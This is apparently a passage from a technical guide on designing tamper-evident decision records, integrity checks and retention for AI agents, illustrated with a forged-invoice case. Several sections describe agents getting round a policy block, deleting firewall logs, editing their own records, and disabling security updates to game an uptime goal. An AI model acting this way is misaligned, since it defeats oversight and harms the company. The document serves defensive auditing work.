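The owner is the person accountable for the agent, and the delegation chain should also lead back to a person. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a broken chain. One agent hands a task to a second, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service and gets sensitive data back. If the log contains only the second agent's call, an investigator can see which agent made it but not who started the work or how the add-on came to be involved.

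Each record should state the AI agent's permissions at the time of the action, not just link to the current settings. Otherwise, if a company lowers its purchasing agent's limit from £50,000 to £20,000 in November, a £48,000 approval from October will look like a breach.

The task needs similar care, because an instruction can disappear during a long session. When the text grows too long for the model, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which the summaries kept an average of only 17% of the users' constraints. If the finance manager had begun a session with "never change bank details", the company would need to know whether the model still had that instruction when it requested the change.

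The company can store each input document once and put its location and hash in the record. A hash is a short code calculated from the document's content, and in practice any edit changes it. The harness should label each input's origin according to the tool call that fetched it, because a document can contain false claims about its own source. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia describe, a single planted line defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each returned text to the call that requested it prevented this.

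A policy's version number doesn't show which of its rules the software enforced, so it is also worth recording which rules the software checked for each action. Agents often receive security rules as text in a file, which the model may not follow. Shah and Kathrotia cite research on such files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software that runs the agent.

Refusals and retries can change the meaning of an action that looks harmless. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, meets a policy block, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent it normally or found a way round the block.

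The record can also include the agent's stated reason for the action, labelled as text the model wrote, because a model's account of its own reasoning may be unreliable.

### The purchasing agent's record

Suppose the pump company's payments policy says that a different person must approve a change of payee, but nobody has built this check into the software. The complete record for call 9 might look like this:

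| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Session 2217, call 9 |
| Times | Tuesday 6 October 2026: requested 07:04:10, took effect 07:04:11 |
| Agent and account | Purchasing agent, using its own account |
| Owner | Accounts payable manager |
| Delegation chain | Finance manager, who set up the daily task → scheduling program → purchasing agent |
| Permissions in force | Read the accounts mailbox and purchase orders; edit any supplier record; approve invoices of up to £50,000 |
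| Task as given | "Process the overnight invoices" |
| Inputs | Email with invoice, from an outside address; purchase order, from the company's own system; existing supplier record. Location and hash of each |
| Source of the new account number | The email only |
| Versions | Model version reported by the provider; prompt 14; supplier-record tool 6; payments policy 3 |
| Action | Update supplier record: castings supplier, account number, new value ending 7715 |
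| Result | Success code |
| Approval | Policy requires a different person. Approver: none. Check in software: none |
| Refusals and retries | None |
| Effect | Supplier database entry 88123: account ending 3308 replaced by account ending 7715 |
| Agent's stated reason | "Supplier has notified us of new bank details" (text from the model) |
| Related record | Call 10: approval of a £48,000 invoice from the same supplier |

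The harness can supply the task, the inputs and most of the versions. The permissions come from the access control system, and the start of the delegation chain comes from the scheduling program's settings. The old account number comes from the database, because the agent's request contained only the new one. The table shows only the last four digits of each account, but the company would keep the full numbers in a store that few people can access.

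An investigator could see within a minute that the new account number came from an outside email and that nobody approved the change. The record can't show who owns the account ending 7715, so someone has to phone the supplier on a number the company already held to find out.

### A shorter record for a scoring model

A scoring model takes no steps of its own, so its record can be much shorter. Here is one for a payment that the bank's fraud model held:

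| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Payment P-5512, 6 October 2026, 11:20:03 |
| Inputs as the model received them | £6,200; first payment to this account; customer's usual payment £900 |
| Model version | 4.2 |
| Score | 0.93 |
| Threshold in force | 0.90 |
| Automatic outcome | Payment held |
| Human override | Released at 13:45 by a fraud analyst, after the customer confirmed it by telephone |

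The bank should save the input values themselves, because the customer's usual payment will be different in six months and nobody could then reproduce the score. The threshold needs its own field because a manager can change it without changing the model. Without that field, this hold would look like a mistake if the bank later raised the threshold to 0.95.

The automatic outcome and the override also need separate fields. If the analyst's release replaced "held" with "released", the bank couldn't count how often its staff disagree with the model. If nobody intervened, the override field should contain "none".

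### What OpenTelemetry covers

A company can take some of its field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for logs, metrics and traces. Many monitoring products accept these formats. In an OpenTelemetry trace, the record of a single operation is called a span, and its named fields are called attributes. The project's semantic conventions specify which attributes to use for which operations, so that different products use the same name for the same thing.

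The most important spans for agents are those that record an agent's invocation and those that record a tool's execution. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the attributes of invocation spans, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes tool spans. The purchasing agent's session would produce an invocation span with a tool span for each tool call, including the call that changed the account number.

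The table maps the field groups to the conventions. Even in the second column, most attributes are either recommended or required only when available.

| Group | Normally present | Present only if switched on | No dedicated attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent ID, name and version | None | Owner, delegation chain |
| Authority | None | System instructions | Permissions and limits in force |
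| Inputs | Data source ID | Messages to the model, retrieved documents | Whether to trust each source |
| Versions | Model requested, model that responded | Tool definitions | Prompt version, policy version |
| Action | Tool name, call ID | Arguments | None |
| Result | Error type | Result the tool returned | None |
| Approvals | None | None | Approver, reason for refusal, link between retries |
| Effect | None | None | Change in the target system |

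With the default settings, the tool span for call 9 would show that the supplier-record tool ran at 07:04 without an error, but it would contain neither account number. The conventional dashboard showed about as much.

OpenTelemetry leaves out message content by default because it is often sensitive and large. Under its conventions, developers can record no content, put it in the span's attributes, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. The conventions recommend separate storage for live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, since it lets the company restrict who can read the content. This suits decision records well, but the conventions do not yet define a common way to write the reference and have only a "TODO" note at that point. Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of their traces to save space, so a company should exempt decision records from sampling.

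Missing attributes are harder to deal with than optional ones. TinyFish argues that the conventions suit a developer who wants to know which build of an agent failed, rather than an auditor who wants to know who authorised the agent, under what constraints and whether those constraints held. The full attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* supports this criticism, as it has no attribute for an approver, a permission or a delegation chain.

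A company can add its own attributes for these fields, though other products won't recognise the names. A recent change to the wider OpenTelemetry specification should make this easier. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) explains that a program will be able to attach an attribute to a context once, and every record from within that context will inherit it. The pump company could attach the delegation chain at the start of a session instead of adding it to each call. Developers can't use the feature until the OpenTelemetry software for their programming language supports it.

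### Whether the conventions are stable

Secondary reports disagree about how settled these conventions are. Business Tech Navigator reported the release of a stable specification. CallSphere's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions for AI Agents in 2026* (2026) claimed that the part covering model calls left experimental status early in the year.

The project's own pages contradict the second claim. In April 2026 the pages for agent and tool spans still had the status "Development", and in May Greptime (2026) found the same status and no public timetable for a stable version. In June, version 1.42.0 moved all the generative AI definitions to a separate repository. The old attribute list now marks each one as moved, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to the new repository without declaring anything stable. According to TrueFoundry, the new repository also labels the conventions "Development".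 Some writers may have taken the move to mean that the definitions were finished. A company should assume that the names can still change unless the project announces a stable release in the new repository.

Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions renamed the attribute for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, existing software built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep the old names by default until the user opts in to the new ones. Two programs in the same company may therefore use different names for the same field, and a detection rule that searches for only one name will miss records that use the other, without producing an error. Storing the version of the conventions with each record makes it possible to translate the names later.

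### Proposals for a fuller record

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format designed for audits. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Being published as a draft doesn't mean the IETF endorses it. The August 2026 revision has a single author and expires in February 2027, so a company can borrow ideas from it but shouldn't treat it as a standard.

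The draft requires 12 fields in every record. They include the agent's identity and version, the session, the type and details of the action, the outcome, and a link to the previous record. The model's identity and a field for human overrides are optional. The override field holds the person's identifier, their reason, and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. A refusal can carry a standard reason code, such as one for a missing permission or for steps in the wrong order. No mandatory field is specifically for an approver or for the permissions in force.

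The draft's most useful idea is a mandatory field that shows whether the program wrote the record before, during or after the action. A log written afterwards can't prove that any check took place beforehand. The draft therefore requires the program to record a refusal or a referral to a person before the action could run. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it extends this requirement to every action that changes data outside the agent. At the pump company, the harness would write one record before it sent the 07:04:10 request and another after the database replied. If the harness crashed in between, the first record would survive.

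Anyone writing rules for this format has to read the timing field together with the outcome. In a record written before the action, "success" means that the agent had permission to proceed, not that the account number changed.

To protect privacy, the draft stores hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the text. If the pump company still has the castings email, it can use the hash to prove that the agent read that version, but if it has deleted the email, it can't recover the account number from the hash.

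Shah and Kathrotia propose recording more about authority and origin. Each record would include the responsible person or system, the permission in use, any approval and its identifier, and the number of times the agent has used that approval. The count matters because an agent might get approval for one change of bank details and use it for two. If each record held only the approver's name, both changes would look properly approved. Their harness would also write a record whenever it summarised earlier text or saved something to the agent's long-term memory, so that an investigator could see where an instruction got lost.

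The researchers tested the design on 240 runs with deliberately introduced faults. They report that it traced the causes of failures and caught violations that logs of tool calls alone missed. Because they built both the software and the faults, the test shows that the design can work but not how much it would help an ordinary company.

### Five conditions for a defensible audit

These formats differ mostly in which fields they make compulsory, and a company needs a way to judge whether its own choice is good enough. Nian and colleagues start with the verdict an auditor has to reach and work back to the evidence it requires. The verdict has five parts: the action, its context, whether the action complied with a policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration. Each part sets a condition that the records must meet.

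| Condition | What the auditor must be able to establish | Example at the pump company |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Both account numbers are in the record |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | Refused attempts and approvals are in the record |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with a rule | The record contains every field the rule needs |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | The chain runs from the agent back to the finance manager |
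| Evidence integrity | Whether the evidence is trustworthy | Nobody could have edited the record unnoticed |

The paper defines measures for each condition. Action recoverability has two, because a log can include an action but omit details needed to reconstruct it. The first is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. The second is the average share of necessary fields recorded for those actions. Suppose the purchasing agent makes four changes in a session and an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct each one. A log that includes all four changes but only two of the five fields for each scores 100% on the first measure and 40% on the second.

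Lifecycle coverage also has two measures: the share of phases that appear in the log, and the total length of the missing ones. One missing phase out of ten might be a single retry or an hour of unrecorded work. An auditor can't tell from these measures whether a phase never happened or happened without leaving a record. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may solve this, but they treat the problem as open.

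The paper argues that all five conditions are necessary because each can fail while the others hold. The argument is persuasive, though the paper acknowledges that it has no formal proof that the list is complete. It also doesn't say what score is good enough, and it doesn't include a full audit of any working system. Its own recording tool, Aegis, meets four of the conditions but only part of the fifth, on responsibility. Aegis records the session and the agent that made a call, but not the full chain behind the call.

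### What one missing field can do

Policy checkability bears most directly on which fields to keep. Nian and colleagues consider rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires the user's approval first". Testing such a rule against a log has three possible results: the action complied, the action broke the rule, or the log is not enough to tell, which they call "undecidable".

Their proposition concerns when this third result must occur. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to decide a rule $\pi$, and let $S_\pi$ be the steps whose records could supply them, with at least one such step. For each step $s$, let $\hat{F}(s)$ be the fields that survive in the log. The rule is decidable only if the log supplies every necessary field somewhere among those steps:

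$$F_\pi \subseteq \bigcup_{s \in S_\pi} \hat{F}(s)$$

If a necessary field is absent from $\hat{F}(s)$ for every step, it is also absent from the union, so the condition fails and the rule is undecidable. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and the paper says it is not a deep result. But it matters considerably in practice, because adding more entries that lack the same field never makes the rule decidable.

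The pump company's rule is that someone other than the requester must approve a change of payee. To check this, an auditor needs to know that the payee changed, who requested the change and who approved it. The table shows how the verdict changes when only the approver field varies.

| Approver field in the record for call 9 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Purchasing director | Complied |
| "None" | Violated |
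| Finance manager | Depends on whether the rule counts the person who set up the task as the requester |
| Deleted | Undecidable |

Without the approver's name, the company can't distinguish a proper change from a fraudulent one, however complete the rest of the log is. It also can't check any other rule about approvals, such as one requiring approvers to be senior enough or to act before the change takes effect. If four of the company's ten rules need the approver's name, it can check at most six.

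The table also shows why an empty field is risky. "None" means the program looked for an approval and didn't find one, but a blank could also mean that nobody connected the approval system to the log. The delegation chain can matter as much as the approver. Without it, an auditor reading the finance manager's row wouldn't know that the approver had also set the task.

The proposition applies only to fields the rule needs in the case at hand. If no payee changed, the company complied whether or not it records approvers. The verdict can also be wrong even when every field is present, because the approver's name could come from a shared login. Many other rules can't be checked by a program, whatever fields are recorded. For example, a program couldn't decide whether the agent "took reasonable care" with the castings email, although a good record would help a person to judge.

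Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which researchers replayed records of past agent sessions through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so when a rule depended on earlier events, the program could do little more than flag risky types of action.

A company can't reliably fill the gap afterwards, either. An investigator may find an approval given by email or in a ticketing system, but later analysis can't recover one that was never recorded. Nian and colleagues tested a way to recover a different missing fact, which agent wrote which part of a text, by hiding statistical signals in the agents' wording. In groups of four to six agents, the method identified the author of 82–87% of the tokens. But a company would have to build in those signals beforehand, and they wouldn't show who approved a payment.

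### Security findings in six open-source projects

Nian and colleagues argue that most agent software isn't ready for auditing, and support this with a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner, Agent Audit, examined the code without running it and produced 617 security findings, rating 269 (44%) as critical. In 64% of all findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data.

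The findings suggest that unsafe handling of a model's requests is common in these projects, but they don't measure whether anyone could audit the agents. The researchers reason that software without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a project could have many unchecked inputs and still keep excellent logs. Several of the six are research projects, and none is the kind of commercial product that would approve a company's invoices.

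The total of 617 findings is also uncertain. Nian and colleagues call it a lower bound, but a scanner can raise false alarms as well as miss problems, and only 134 of the findings were in its highest confidence tier. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings on another agent platform, OpenClaw, then automatically classified 615 of them as probable false positives. Most of those reflected a deliberate design choice in OpenClaw, so the same proportion may not apply to the six projects. The researchers developed the scanner themselves and say independent replication would strengthen their case.

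### A minimum set of fields

A company should choose which fields to keep based on the rules it wants to enforce. For each rule, it can list the facts needed to tell whether an action followed it and check that the record has a field for each fact. Some fields are necessary for almost any rule. A few more are worth the extra storage and effort for actions that could do serious harm, such as payments, changes of payee, grants of access, deletions and changes to security settings.

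| Group | Every decision | Add for high-impact actions |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and times | Session, call, time of request | Separate entries before and after the action |
| Identity | Agent, account, owner, person who started the task | Every link in the delegation chain |
| Authority | Task as given, permission used | All permissions and limits in force; instructions still in the model's context |
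| Inputs | Location, hash and origin of each input used | Stored copy of each input, source of each important value |
| Versions | Model, prompt, tools, policy | Which policy rules the software enforced |
| Action | Tool and full arguments | Exact request that the approver saw |
| Result | Response or error | Nothing further |
| Approvals | Approver or "none"; refusals and retries | Time and identifier of the approval, number of uses |
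| Effect | Reference to the target system's log entry | Old and new values, and a check of the system after the change |

Recording the exact request that the approver saw makes it possible to detect when the agent does something different from what was approved. For example, a director might approve new bank details for the castings supplier after seeing an account ending 3380, and the agent might then enter one ending 7715. If the record contained only the director's name, that change would look properly approved.

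Before the agent goes live, the company can test the design with a few invented cases. Someone who didn't build the system should try to apply each rule to the decision records alone. If they have to ask a colleague what happened, the record needs another field.

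## Protecting, limiting and keeping the logs

The decision record for call 9 is good evidence only if nobody has changed it since 07:04. If the purchasing agent could edit its own records, an attacker who controlled the agent could put the purchasing director's name in the approver field, and an auditor would conclude that the change of payee followed the rules. The company also has to decide who may read the records and when to delete them, because they contain sensitive information and take up a lot of space.

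### Keeping the agent away from its own log

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the danger with an organisation that lets an agent write almost anywhere in its devices' file systems to install software patches. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch to every device and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. Firewall logs list the network connections that the firewall allowed or blocked, so the employee may have erased the evidence of an intrusion. The attack needs no technical skill because the agent's permissions already allow the deletion.

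The agencies recommend isolating agents in environments with no write access to logs. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews and approves it. A company needs both measures, because an agent that can't delete a log directly may still be able to get it deleted through another agent or an administrator's tool.

At the pump company, the harness could send each record directly to a log service on another machine. The harness's account would be allowed to add records but not change or delete them, and the agent's tools would run under a different account with no access to the service. An attacker who took over the harness could then add false records but couldn't remove the true ones already sent. The staff who run the agent shouldn't administer the log service, since they might want to hide a mistake.

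Some settings changes have the same effect as deletion. If an agent shortens the log's retention period from a year to a day, the storage system will delete records more than a day old. The company should require a person's approval for these changes too, and for any request to switch logging off.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues rate log protection on four levels. Only two of the approaches they surveyed used any cryptography to protect their records.

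| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | None | Anyone with write access can change a record unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | The system refuses to delete or reorder records | Nothing in the records themselves reveals an edit if someone gets round the restriction |
| 2: hash-chained | Each record's hash depends on the one before | Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate the hashes |
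| 3: signed | Records or batches carry a digital signature | Someone who steals the signing key can sign false records |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. This lets an outside auditor verify the log without trusting the company's system. The private key has to be stored where the agent can't reach it, because otherwise the agent could sign a false log.

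A higher level doesn't make the lower ones unnecessary. If the storage allows deletion, anyone can delete a signed log along with its signatures. The company should therefore combine append-only storage with hashes and signatures.

### A chain of three records

In a hash chain, each record's hash depends on all the records before it. If $H$ is the hash function and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value, the hash of record $i$ is

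$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{record}_i)$$

Suppose a log contains three calls from session 2217, and someone later changes the account number in the second record to the supplier's old one, ending 3308. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Original content | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call 8: opened the castings supplier's email | 4b1e | 4b1e |
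| 2 | Call 9: changed the account to one ending 7715 | c07a | 95d3 |
| 3 | Call 10: approved the £48,000 invoice | 2f86 | e1b4 |

To verify the log, a program starts from $h_0$ and recalculates each hash in turn. Record 1 still gives 4b1e, but record 2 gives 95d3 instead of the stored c07a, so the program reports a change at record 2. Deleting record 2 would also cause a mismatch, because the program would calculate record 3's hash from 4b1e instead of c07a.

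A careful attacker could replace c07a with 95d3. Record 3 would then fail the check, because its stored hash depends on c07a. But the hash function is public, so the attacker could also replace 2f86 with e1b4, and the altered log would pass. To catch this, the company needs a copy of 2f86 that the attacker can't reach, or signatures made with a key that the attacker doesn't have.

Removing the end of the log is easier still. If someone deletes record 3, the payment approval is gone, but the log now ends at c07a and every remaining hash is correct. Signing each record doesn't help, because the signatures on records 1 and 2 remain valid. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a signed log of this kind for agents that work across organisations. Its claim that the log reveals later edits and deletions from the middle doesn't cover deletions from the end.

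The remedy is to store the latest hash and the number of records somewhere else. The pump company could send them to its external auditor every hour. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) compares several other places, including a public log, a timestamping service and a blockchain. It favours the blockchain, its own design, because anyone can check the hash there without the parties first agreeing on a method. It also rates the blockchain as the most expensive option, and a company with one auditor has little need for it.

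If the company stores the hash only after every 100 records, someone could remove up to 99 recent records unnoticed. It is worth storing the hash immediately after each payment or change of payee.

A hash chain can't show whether a record was true when the program wrote it. If the harness had recorded 3308 when the agent requested 7715, the chain would preserve the error. It also can't reveal an action that the program never recorded. Nguyen and Husain describe their log as a record of allowed actions, so a refused attempt might leave no entry and the chain would still verify. Reconciling the log with the supplier database can reveal both problems.

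### What the protection costs

Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, the recording tool described earlier, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the added delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 for 99%. These figures cover the whole process of intercepting a call, including extracting its contents, sending them to Aegis, classifying them and checking them against policy. The same process produces signed, hash-chained records, so the delay covers both checking and recording.

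Hashing probably accounts for very little of this delay. In a test of 10,000 events on a single processor core, *AuditWeave* (2026) took 0.022 milliseconds to record each event with a hash chain and 0.0002 milliseconds without one. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports a median of 0.048 milliseconds for recording with a chain, and *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports less than 0.015 milliseconds for updating the chain alone. These are developers' tests of their own software on different machines, so they don't show which product is fastest. But even at 0.048 milliseconds each, chaining 200,000 records a day would take less than ten seconds of processing. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, according to Nian and colleagues, so users probably wouldn't notice even the full 8.3 milliseconds.

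*Authenticated Workflows* avoids some of the delay by writing its audit log asynchronously, so the agent can continue before the record reaches storage. However, a crash can destroy records still waiting to be written. This risk may be acceptable when the agent looks up a purchase order, but before a payment, the harness should wait for the log service to confirm that it has stored the record.

### Sensitive information in the log

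The Five Eyes agencies warn that agent systems attract attackers because they bring together users' prompts, company documents and secrets such as API keys. A log of everything an agent reads is attractive for the same reason. The pump company's accounts mailbox contains suppliers' prices, employees' expense claims and perhaps a password emailed to a colleague. An employee with no access to the mailbox could read all of this in the log unless the company restricted access to the log too.

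The company could store everything, remove sensitive details before writing the log, or keep the content in a separate encrypted store.

| Approach | What the log contains | Investigations it makes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Full capture | All prompts, documents and results | None while the log exists, but cost or law may force the company to delete it before anyone investigates |
| Redaction at writing | Text without the sensitive details | Any that depend on a removed detail, such as where a payment went or whose data leaked |
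| Separate encrypted content | Decision records, with the location and hash of the content | Text searches by anyone without the key; any that need the content after the company destroys the key |

*AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends redacting personal information before it reaches storage and calls this the only reliable place to do it. AWS also sells a filter that does this. The advice is clearly right for passwords. An investigator may need to know that an email contained a password, so that someone can change the password, but doesn't need to see it.

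Redacting account numbers would do more harm. If a filter replaced both of the castings supplier's account numbers with "[REDACTED]", the record for call 9 would show that the account had changed. But nobody could compare the new number with the one in the email, or search for other suppliers whose payments now went to the same account. Filters also make mistakes, and the company can't recover text they wrongly remove.

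One compromise is to replace each account number with a code, always using the same code for the same number. An investigator could then find every supplier paid into one account without seeing the account number. An ordinary hash is a poor choice because an attacker could hash all 100 million possible eight-digit UK account numbers on a laptop and look for a match. A keyed hash is safer because calculating it also requires a secret key.

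The same weakness affects logs that store hashes instead of text. Nguyen and Husain's log keeps only a hash of each tool call's arguments, which they argue lets someone check the record without seeing sensitive content. Their argument is reasonable for a long email, but an attacker who knows everything in a request except the account number could find it by hashing the request with each possible number until the result matches the log.

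For most companies, the best default is to remove passwords before anything is written to the logs and to keep emails and attachments in separate encrypted storage. Staff can do routine checks with the decision records, and only a few people can open the emails and attachments. The store should log each time someone opens one. The main drawback is that programs that search the text, for example for instructions hidden in an email, need the key or have to run before encryption.

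Separate storage also lets the company delete personal data without breaking the hash chain. If the chained record for call 9 contains only the hash of the castings email, the company can delete the email and the chain will still verify. If the record contained the email itself, deleting the email would change the record and break the chain. The company can also encrypt each session's content with a different key. Destroying a session's key then makes every copy of its content unreadable, including copies in backups.

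### How much there is to store

A few dozen invoices a day produce little data, but a larger company's agents might take 200,000 actions a day between them. If each decision record takes 8 KB, the daily total is

$$200{,}000 \times 8\ \text{KB} = 1.6\ \text{GB}$$

Keeping the full context, meaning everything the model had in front of it at each action, might raise the average to 100 KB:

$$200{,}000 \times 100\ \text{KB} = 20\ \text{GB a day, or } 7.3\ \text{TB a year}$$

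These sizes are assumptions, and a company should measure its own sessions before buying storage. Much of the 100 KB is probably text repeated from earlier actions, so storing each document only once would reduce the total considerably. Disks are fairly cheap, but many monitoring products charge by volume, and a larger store exposes more information if someone breaks in.

Most searches don't need the full text. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a prototype that keeps 0.05 KB of indexed data per execution ready for searching and retrieves the full trace only when someone needs it. If each action counted as one execution, the larger company's index would grow by only 10 MB a day.

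### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's specific rules on logs apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Approving suppliers' invoices isn't in Annex III, so these rules probably don't apply to the purchasing agent. They would apply to an agent that screened applicants for a job at the pump company's German office.

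Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider (which supplies the system) and the deployer (which uses it). The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains or any other protection against tampering.

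Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same duty for deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Microsoft's default of 180 days for Copilot audit logs is just short of six months, so a deployer relying on those logs for a high-risk system would need to keep them longer.

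None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

| System | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk product covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market or in use before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Companies shouldn't rely heavily on the exemption for agents, because vendors often replace the underlying model, which a regulator might consider a significant change. The Omnibus also amended many other parts of the Act, so companies should check the current consolidated text.

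Data-protection law limits how long a company can keep the same logs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as they need it for their stated purpose. datenschutz-notizen, a data-protection blog, describes the AI Act's six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. A company using a high-risk system can cite the Act as its reason for keeping personal data for those six months, but needs another reason to keep it longer, such as the time it takes to discover a fraud. The Act's minimum would not cover the purchasing agent's logs, so the company would need such a reason from the first day.

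Financial institutions have an additional rule. Article 19(2), which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires providers subject to governance requirements under EU financial services law to "maintain the logs" as part of the documentation they keep under that law. Cyberday reproduces the equivalent rule for deployers. A bank that uses a high-risk model to assess loan applicants therefore can't assume it may delete the logs after six months. The AI Act sets no separate period for these institutions, so the bank has to check the financial rules that govern its records.

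### A retention plan

A company should keep session content for longer than it usually takes someone to notice a problem. The castings supplier may not ask about its missing £48,000 until its 30-day payment terms have run out, and the two companies may then argue for weeks about what happened. If the pump company deleted session content after 30 days, it would lose the forged email at about the time someone started looking for it.

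AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7–14 days, operational logs for 30–90 days and compliance logs for 1–7 years, depending on the law. The larger company could adapt these ranges as follows, assuming that 1% of its 200,000 daily actions are high-impact ones such as payments:

| Data | Added each day | Keep for | Total stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of every action (92 KB each) | 18.4 GB | 90 days | 1.66 TB |
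| Decision record of every action (8 KB each) | 1.6 GB | 1 year | 0.58 TB |
| Separate copy of records and context for high-impact actions (100 KB each) | 0.2 GB | 7 years | 0.51 TB |

The total levels off at about 2.75 TB, compared with 51 TB for keeping everything for seven years. Ninety days gives the supplier time to complain and the company time to investigate. One year covers an annual audit and exceeds the AI Act's six-month minimum, which applies if one of the agents is high-risk. Seven years is the longest period in AWS's range, and the finance department should replace it with the period set by the tax and accounting law that applies to the company. The department should also check whether it needs to keep all the personal data in the context for that long.

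The main drawback is losing the context of low-impact actions after 90 days. If someone discovers five months later that an agent read the wrong supplier directory, the records will show which version of the directory it used but not everything else it read.

For compliance logs, AWS recommends storage that nobody can alter, such as its Object Lock feature in compliance mode. Even an administrator can't delete the logs until the retention period ends. This suits decision records but is risky for emails and attachments, because the company couldn't remove personal data stored by mistake. Encrypting that content avoids the problem, because the company can make it unreadable by destroying the key.

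A scheduled program should delete expired data, using its own account, and keep a list of what it has deleted. Staff must be able to pause it when an investigation starts. The program must also preserve the hash chain, so if it deletes records 1 and 2 from the earlier example, it must keep the hash c07a, which is needed to verify record 3. High-impact records need their own chain, because deleting the ordinary records around them after a year would leave gaps throughout a shared one.

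## Decisions that create security exposure

A company can have a complete, tamper-proof record of a decision that made it easier to defraud. For example, a finance manager might give an instruction to switch off telephone confirmation of new bank details. The record would name an approver with the authority to make the change, and an auditor would find that it complied with the rules, so only someone who checked the setting itself would notice the security gap.

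### Why the action alone is not enough

How dangerous an action is often depends on its context. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of a push, the command that sends code to a shared repository. A push is routine if the repository is private, but the same push is a leak if the repository is public. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes a similar point about approvals, where the information someone needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

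Separate decisions can also combine to create an exposure, even when each is properly authorised. Suppose an agent gives a contractor access to a shared folder in March, and another agent moves the payroll file into that folder in May. A rule about sequences of actions could catch this if somebody had anticipated the combination, but a list of who can open the payroll file would show the contractor's access even if nobody had.

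The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. They call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the purpose. The example shows why a company shouldn't judge an agent only by the figure it was told to improve. Uptime would rise, and the agent might have permission to change the update settings. A weekly list of machines without recent patches would show the problem.

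### How to check the state

A state check compares two snapshots of the same settings, one from before a decision and one from after. The company chooses the settings that matter, such as who can approve payments. A program then records them through an account that the agent can't use and lists the differences. Someone matches each difference to an independent business record and decides whether the new state is acceptable.

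At the pump company, a comparison for the day of the castings invoice might look like this, if the finance manager had given the instruction that morning:

| Setting | Monday 18:00 | Tuesday 18:00 | Business record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castings supplier's account | Ending 3308 | Ending 7715 | No confirmation call |
| Telephone confirmation | On | Off | Finance manager's instruction |
| People who can approve payments | 4 | 5 | HR record of a new accounts clerk |

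Someone should investigate the change of account immediately, because it has no explanation, while there is a good reason for the new approver. The finance manager's instruction explains why telephone confirmation is off but doesn't make that safe. The company could switch confirmation back on, or hold every payment to a recently changed account until someone has checked it.

The business record must come from a system that the agent can't write to. If the purchasing agent can create change requests, a matching request proves very little.

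Daily snapshots miss anything that appears and disappears between them. An agent could make a folder public at 10:00 and private again at 10:20, and neither snapshot would show the change. The company should also run a check straight after each high-impact action. It still needs the scheduled comparison, which can find unlogged changes, including those made by unregistered agents.

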